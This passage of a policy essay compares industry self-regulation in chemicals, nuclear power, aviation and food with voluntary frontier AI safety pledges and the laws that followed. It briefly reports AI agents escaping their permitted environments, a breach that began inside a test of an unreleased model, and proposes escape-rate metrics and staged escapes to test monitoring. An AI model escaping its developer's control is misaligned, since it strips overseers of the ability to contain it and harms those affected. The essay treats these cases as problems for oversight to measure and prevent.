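Critics had long blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of outside checks. The trade association approved mandatory certification in 2002, started it in 2004 and required it of all members from 2005. Each company had to obtain its first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King writes in a Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping to improve the programme.

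*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement, but neither study supports the hope that auditors would make the programme effective.

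The most likely reason is that auditors certified companies' management systems, not their emissions. A company could have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. Certification has looked more effective elsewhere. Several studies in Li and colleagues' review found that factories certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did improve.

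| Study | What it measured | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Emissions, 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members improved slightly more slowly, but not significantly so when compared with their own past |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Emissions, 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Serious accidents, 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants |
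| Vidovic and colleagues | Effect of certification on emissions, 1996–2010 | 821 | None discernible |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of certification on accidents, 1996–2010 | 1,136 | None significant |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators built a much stricter programme. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

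About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches people at work and reads their procedures. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all member companies at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant therefore faces competitors who know the rating and could suffer if the plant has an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, and charges more for poorly rated plants.

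INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down reactors. According to King and Lenox, INPO normally keeps its findings confidential but has twice chosen to share them with the commission, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. INPO knew the plant's problems in more detail than the commission did, but its advice had much more influence once the plant was losing money every day.

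Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote the standard history of INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The shutdown record is consistent with his view. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. However, the commission's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed to the decline. Because every operator joined INPO at about the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. This is common in concentrated industries, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, and frontier AI is one of them.

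The inspections could also miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the commission had noticed. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

### Aviation

Voluntary programmes in aviation have focused on learning about mistakes before they cause a crash. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty if the error was unintentional and the person reports it within ten days. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear that a report will count against them.

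In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on improvements. The team aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and by its own account it reduced the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Members adopted many of its improvements without waiting for a new rule. But new technology and regulation were also making flying safer, and again there is no group of similar airlines that stayed out to compare with.

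*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that industry groups can use companies' expertise without overburdening them. Most of its recommendations are for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, but two are for national regulators.

Their choice of cases limits their conclusion, because they picked two industries in which they consider industry groups to have been key to better safety. Two successes can show how such a group works, but not how often one succeeds. Both industries also operate under regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a reactor. The same objection applies to Wildeford's use of aviation as a model for AI, since airlines share information voluntarily within a system of compulsory licences and inspections.

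### Food and drink in England

England's efforts to reduce salt in food allow a rough comparison between strict and loose government supervision of voluntary promises. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency pressed food companies to use less salt. Companies had no legal duty to comply, but the agency set targets for different kinds of food and monitored progress closely. In 2011 the government moved this work into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and largely reported on their own progress.

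Anthony Laverty of Imperial College London and colleagues later estimated that people's salt intake fell more slowly under the Responsibility Deal than before it. Men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year from 2003 to 2010, but by 0.11 grams a year under the deal. For women, the annual fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. Laverty's team calculated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease in England by 2017.

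Food companies may have made the easy reductions first, in which case progress would have slowed under any scheme. The researchers also could not observe what would have happened in England if the old arrangement had continued. The comparison is still useful because both schemes were voluntary, which makes the looser supervision a plausible cause of the slower progress.

A separate evaluation by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that most companies had probably pledged food and alcohol measures they were already taking. Critics have made the same charge against the White House Accord, but the British researchers supported theirs by checking when the companies' measures had begun.

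### Reviews of many programmes

Individual cases can mislead, so some researchers have looked across many programmes. Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese argue that a programme's total effect depends mainly on how many companies join and how much each changes. If 20% of an industry's polluters join and each cuts its pollution by 5% because of the programme, total pollution falls by only about 1%, assuming members and non-members pollute equally.

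Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, used this framework to review environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and developing countries. They found that programmes rarely attract a large share of polluters and that any effects that studies detect are generally small. Programmes worked best where the government could check members' claims and compulsory rules were a real possibility.

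Participation is less of a problem in frontier AI, because a few companies build most of the leading models and most of them have signed some voluntary commitment. Averages are also less informative, because a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

Evidence on particular programmes is often disputed. Under the 33/50 programme, companies promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA launched the programme in 1990 but measured the cuts from 1988, so companies got credit for reductions they had made before it began. Studies that Li and colleagues cite disagree about whether the programme itself reduced pollution. A study by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides covered more than 30,000 companies in several programmes and found that participants did worse than non-participants, according to EPOnline's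 *Study* (2008).

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies carry out their promises to police themselves, using American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that pledges will reform the worst companies.

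They also found that sites that had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions were more likely to follow through. This can be reconciled with the view that voluntary programmes need a regulatory threat, although the two seem to conflict. A company that promises only to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once it no longer faces that penalty. Regular inspections keep up the pressure after it has promised.

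### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

Five conditions recur in the programmes with the best records: companies share a reputation, outsiders or peers inspect them, they face consequences for failure, a regulator can step in, and somebody measures the results. King adds, in an essay for the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes need a forum where members can revise the rules as circumstances change. AI companies have one, the Frontier Model Forum.

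They also share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes where the public thinks an industry is inherently unsafe or cannot control itself. AI is starting to fit that description, and Anthropic has warned investors that a rival's accident could hurt it too. But while a shared reputation led chemical companies to create Responsible Care, it did not make them cut their emissions. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem instead of solving it.

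Competition is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection in AI than it was in nuclear power. When INPO began, most American nuclear operators were regulated local monopolies, so one could help another without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors. A rival's engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn things OpenAI has good commercial reasons to hide.

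Inspection in AI has improved but is still far from INPO's. Some companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's public models, but neither arrangement covers every leading developer at regular intervals. Certification in the chemical industry is also a warning to companies hiring auditors under the White House Accord. An auditor who confirms only that a company has a process for setting thresholds will not catch thresholds that are too high.

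No AI company faces a penalty from its peers comparable to INPO's. The Seoul signatories did not agree to expel anyone who broke a promise, and their insurers do not share a set of safety ratings. Developers could copy some of INPO's approach without a new law by having an evaluator with no commercial ties to any of them compare their security and response times, then showing the same confidential results to every chief executive. This would cost little, and it resembles the part of Responsible Care that seems to have reduced accidents. But shame works best on executives who want their peers' respect, and some AI executives already criticise each other in public with no visible effect.

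Frontier AI differs most clearly from nuclear power and aviation in lacking a strong regulator. No American agency licenses frontier models or has the routine power to stop a developer's training run, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. State attorneys general are asking courts to restrict OpenAI, but a lawsuit is slow and depends on the facts of one case. The threat of future legislation can partly substitute for a regulator if companies believe it.

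Measurement may be the easiest condition to improve. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because factories had to report emissions whether or not they joined. The results would have been much less trustworthy if only members had reported, or if each company had chosen what to count. King and Lenox warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

The worst AI accidents are too rare to serve as a measure of safety. Nuclear operators had the same difficulty with meltdowns, so they counted unplanned shutdowns and other signs of trouble. AI developers could count how often an agent leaves its permitted environment, how long staff take to stop it after the first alert, and how soon the company tells the people affected. They would need common definitions, and they would also have to report how much they use their agents, because a company with 20 escapes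 in 10 million hours of agent activity has a lower rate than one with 5 escapes in 1 million hours. A company with poor monitoring would report fewer escapes than it had, so inspectors would need to stage some and check how many the company detected.

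## Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Frontier AI has no regulator as strong as the one behind the nuclear industry's programme, so it matters whether pledges bring one closer. Wildeford thinks they do, because companies that try out a practice are in effect drafting a later law. The opposite view is that companies make pledges to prevent a law, doing just enough to remove the demand for one.

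The companies presented their 2023 pledges as a step towards law, describing them in the White House's archived *Voluntary AI Commitments* as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". But a company that wanted to avoid regulation might have agreed to the same wording.

### How volunteering can forestall a law

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell have done much of the work on why companies might make voluntary improvements to avoid regulation. They set out the basic model with Steven Hackett in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In the model, citizens who want a law have to organise, lobby and pay for experts. They will do so only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do, so an industry can avoid the law by improving its own conduct until the further gain from a law is no longer worth the effort.

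Suppose a law would require 10 units of safety, each worth 4 to the public and costing the industry 1. A campaign for the law costs the public 12 and has an even chance of success. If the industry volunteers nothing, the public's expected gain from a campaign is 20, which exceeds the cost. If the industry volunteers 4 units, the law would add only 6, worth 24, and the expected gain falls to 12. This only equals the cost, so the public no longer has a reason to campaign. The industry spends 4 on the units it volunteers and avoids an expected cost of 5.

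The public also gains, getting 16 from the pledge instead of an expected 8 from campaigning (20 − 12). Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett likewise found that forestalling a law can leave both sides better off when the cost of the political fight is included. But if the industry delivers only 1 of the 4 units it pledged, the public gets 4, which is less than the 8 it could expect from campaigning.

If an accident angers the public and cuts the cost of a campaign from 12 to 4, the industry has to volunteer 8 units to prevent a campaign. That is more than the 5 it expects to lose if it volunteers nothing and risks a law. Pledges should therefore be best at forestalling a law when the threat of regulation is moderate.

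Under both views, companies would make pledges when regulation looks likely, so the timing of a pledge is weak evidence for either. Later events are more informative. If pledges lead to law, later statutes should require the practices companies volunteered and attach penalties. If pledges delay law, officials should cite them as a reason to wait, and support for new bills should fade. A statute might also require only what companies already do, in which case the pledges would have helped it pass but limited its contents.

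### From published frameworks to legal duties

The published safety framework is the best example to trace, because it began as one company's policy in 2023 and became a promise by sixteen organisations at Seoul in 2024. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since required versions of it by law.

The pledges did little to bring about the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and national governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced the Seoul commitments. Under the act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act does not say that developers need a safety framework, but independent experts added one to the July 2025 code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write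 a framework with risk tiers, send it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it. It needs to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce risks. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep the rules for these models softer by proposing to rely on codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This is the clearest European case of governments offering self-regulation as an alternative to law, but the proposal mostly failed.

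California came closer to copying the pledges. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. If the developer makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, which should make it harder to drop a promise quietly. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, partly because it would legally require practices that leading developers already followed.

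New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier safety in SB 315.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents; those that sign the code's safety chapter also write and follow a framework | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
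| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million for each violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

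These laws give Donelan's smoke alarm some legal force, because a company in California must now publish its trigger and its response. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. Two years earlier, the same complaint would only have embarrassed the company. Each company still chooses its own threshold, however, so a developer that sets it too high complies with California law as long as it follows its framework.

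The American fines are also tiny for the largest developers. A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. At the same rate, the European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, enough to make a company reconsider a launch.

California and New York both considered stricter laws before settling on these. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act contained a similar ban, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. Both states kept the requirement to publish a framework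 because companies were already used to doing so, and dropped the requirements that companies had never volunteered for.

The pledges may therefore have limited these laws as well as supplied their content. The evidence that they limited the laws is weaker, because Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use, not that pledges had made it unnecessary. Companies also lobbied against the stricter bills, and would presumably have done so without the pledges. But OpenAI did use a voluntary commitment to argue against a separate state regime. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

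### The June order and the August framework

The federal government has relied most on voluntary arrangements. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

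Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can give the government early access to a powerful model, but doesn't need a licence or permission to release it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access before the developer released the model to other trusted partners, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, as the lobbying firm BGR explained in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump opens the order by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

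The order gave officials until 1 August to write a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what result would make a model "covered", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The government would set a threshold itself, which the Seoul signatories never asked it to do, though the public may never learn what that threshold is.

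The result was the unpublished framework that officials presented to the leading companies in early August. It covered closed models that were state of the art and posed a national security risk, but a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies were to submit versions close to launch, keep the model in a secure environment during the review, and limit their own staff's access to it. The limit on staff access is useful because few pledges restrict what a company does with a model before release, but it would apply only during the weeks of the review.

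A voluntary review can become hard to refuse. The law firm Taft told clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part might become an industry norm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported. The government has also shown that it can stop a developer without a frontier AI law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies may therefore treat a request from officials as close to an order. They would have more protection under a statute, because they would know in advance what the government could demand.

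### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September has no test score or threshold in it at all. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, and agreed on four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any faults;
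3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The Accord's signatories promised more outside checking than companies did at Seoul, by adding an auditor, but less on almost everything else. The Accord does not specify what result would stop a release, and it names no common method of testing, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. The Accord alone is therefore not enough to predict what any of the six companies would do with a dangerous model.

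There is no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose. The signatories were more open to a law than Trump was. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that their companies were "committed" to the controls whether or not the law required them. That commitment is firmer than the sentence about what each company "should" do, and it would give a regulator a stronger basis for acting against a signatory that did nothing.

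Trump then assigned the follow-up to a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thus helps run a cooperative scheme with companies that his own agency is investigating. This might make the companies take the Accord more seriously, or it might make the investigation gentler.

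Under the timetable that the task force and the signatories agreed on 3 December, the external auditors and internal teams are due by 31 December 2026, but the minimum internal standards that the auditors will presumably check are not due until 31 January 2027. This order could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, though they would then be judging their own work. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance. Because each company promised only to aim for this, it could miss the meeting without breaking its pledge.

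### The bills in Congress

If the Accord was meant to reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, it has not worked very well so far. Several bills were already in progress when the companies signed, and the bills' supporters have kept pursuing them.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with other House members in July. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, but it is good evidence that pledges supply the content of proposed laws, because companies had volunteered some version of nearly all these measures before July.

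Much of the argument over the bill is about how it would affect state laws. In June the sponsors published a draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By the end of the month Obernolte had not agreed, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

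This disagreement matters for pledges because a weak federal law could forestall stronger state laws, much as a pledge can forestall a law. If Congress required only what companies already do and barred states from requiring more, the pledges would become law but would also prevent stronger rules. Under Trahan's version, California could still set stricter rules.

Anthropic's own draft bill raises the same question. Company representatives showed it to members of Congress in the autumn. According to CNA's summary of a Politico account, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.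 California uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, so ideas seem to be moving from state law to federal proposals as well as from pledges to law. The bill would also override certain state laws, including some of California's.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Its position is consistent only if its own bill counts as strong. The power to stop a model goes well beyond anything in the Accord, but it would apply only when the danger was already imminent.

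Some bills came more from the summer's accidents than from the pledges. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. No company had offered the government this power. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the breach that inspired it, which involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

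Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own plan on 7 October, a week after the Accord. She wants federal safety standards, continuous testing, and audits before a developer releases a covered model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package.

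In November the Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question did not separate worries about dangerous models from worries about electricity bills, so the result does not show support for any particular safety law. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus.

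Even so, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

The idea that pledges forestall law fits the federal record better than the state record, mainly because of the president. He opposes legislation and offers voluntary agreements instead, and he has acted against state AI laws, partly through a Justice Department litigation task force. But nobody has shown that Congress would have passed an AI law without the pledges. It has failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, although few people believe that technology companies have privacy under control. Party division, lobbying and the threat of a veto could explain the absence of an AI law even without any pledges.

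### Britain since Bletchley

The smoke alarm comparison came from Britain, where ministers have spent three years deciding whether to give the idea legal force. A month after Donelan's speech, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet understand. In February 2024 Donelan's department accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems, but only once the risks were better understood. This is close to Wildeford's view of pledges as a way to learn.

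Shortly before the 2024 election, a House of Commons committee said in *Governance of AI* that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Labour won the election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government told the committee it agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and would shortly publish a consultation on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to put its testing institute on a statutory footing. At that point, pledges seemed to be leading to law in Britain.

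Ministers have since talked less about a law and more about the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, an MP asked about making tests compulsory before release. According to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had examined more than 30. One would expect such an answer if the voluntary arrangement were helping to delay a law.

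Narayan explained the policy more fully to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said that existing laws, such as those on privacy and equality, apply to AI mostly after release, while the institute assesses models and helps to reduce risks beforehand. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system in advance if they found a serious risk. His main example was a set of conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law. She observed that Britain has a system of prior approval for medicines but no real one for AI. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine.

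He also told the committee that international discussion had moved on from Bletchley, which he called "insular" and "elite", to current harms, such as those to children. The government was then seeking new powers over chatbots, so it was willing to legislate on AI when it saw a specific harm. Its reluctance to legislate on frontier models may therefore reflect its priorities more than its trust in the companies.

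On 20 May Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked Narayan in the Commons whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient. The minister began his answer with the regulations that already apply to AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Westminster Brief records that he had just named the government's three methods: the institute, a private industry of AI checkers and "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use does little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

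The Hugging Face breach revived the question. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the government believed voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or was considering new legal requirements. She also asked which incidents companies had to report and whether he thought those rules were adequate. In the letter, published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she requested a reply by 18 September. It is unclear whether he has answered.

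Britain fits the view that pledges delay law fairly well, although the companies may not have intended that result. Their cooperation gave ministers an institute that most countries would want, and a good answer when asked what they were doing about AI. But there are other explanations for the delay. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers also want AI investment, and they may not want to annoy the American developers they depend on for access to models for testing.

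### The same pledges, different outcomes

When companies signed the Seoul commitments, the EU already had a law on the way. California and New York passed theirs within about nineteen months, and the US federal government and the UK still have none. The commitments cannot explain this difference, because the companies made the same ones to everyone. Local politics explains it better. The European Commission had started on its law three years before Seoul, California and New York each had one party in control of both the legislature and the governor's office, and Trump opposes a federal law.

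The pledges to publish a framework seem to have influenced what laws contain more than whether they pass. They help explain why the European code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all rely on a framework that the developer writes for itself. Legislators could have started with something else, such as a licence, a government test or compulsory insurance.

Researchers could test whether pledges lead to law or delay it by comparing drafts of the same bill. If companies were drafting the law through their pledges, the surviving clauses would be ones they had already promised to follow, and legislators would say they trust those clauses because companies have tried them. If companies were forestalling the law, legislators would drop stricter clauses and cite the pledges as the reason. New York's bill kept its framework and lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the drafts alone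 fit both accounts. The letters companies sent to the governor's office while she negotiated the amendments would be more revealing.
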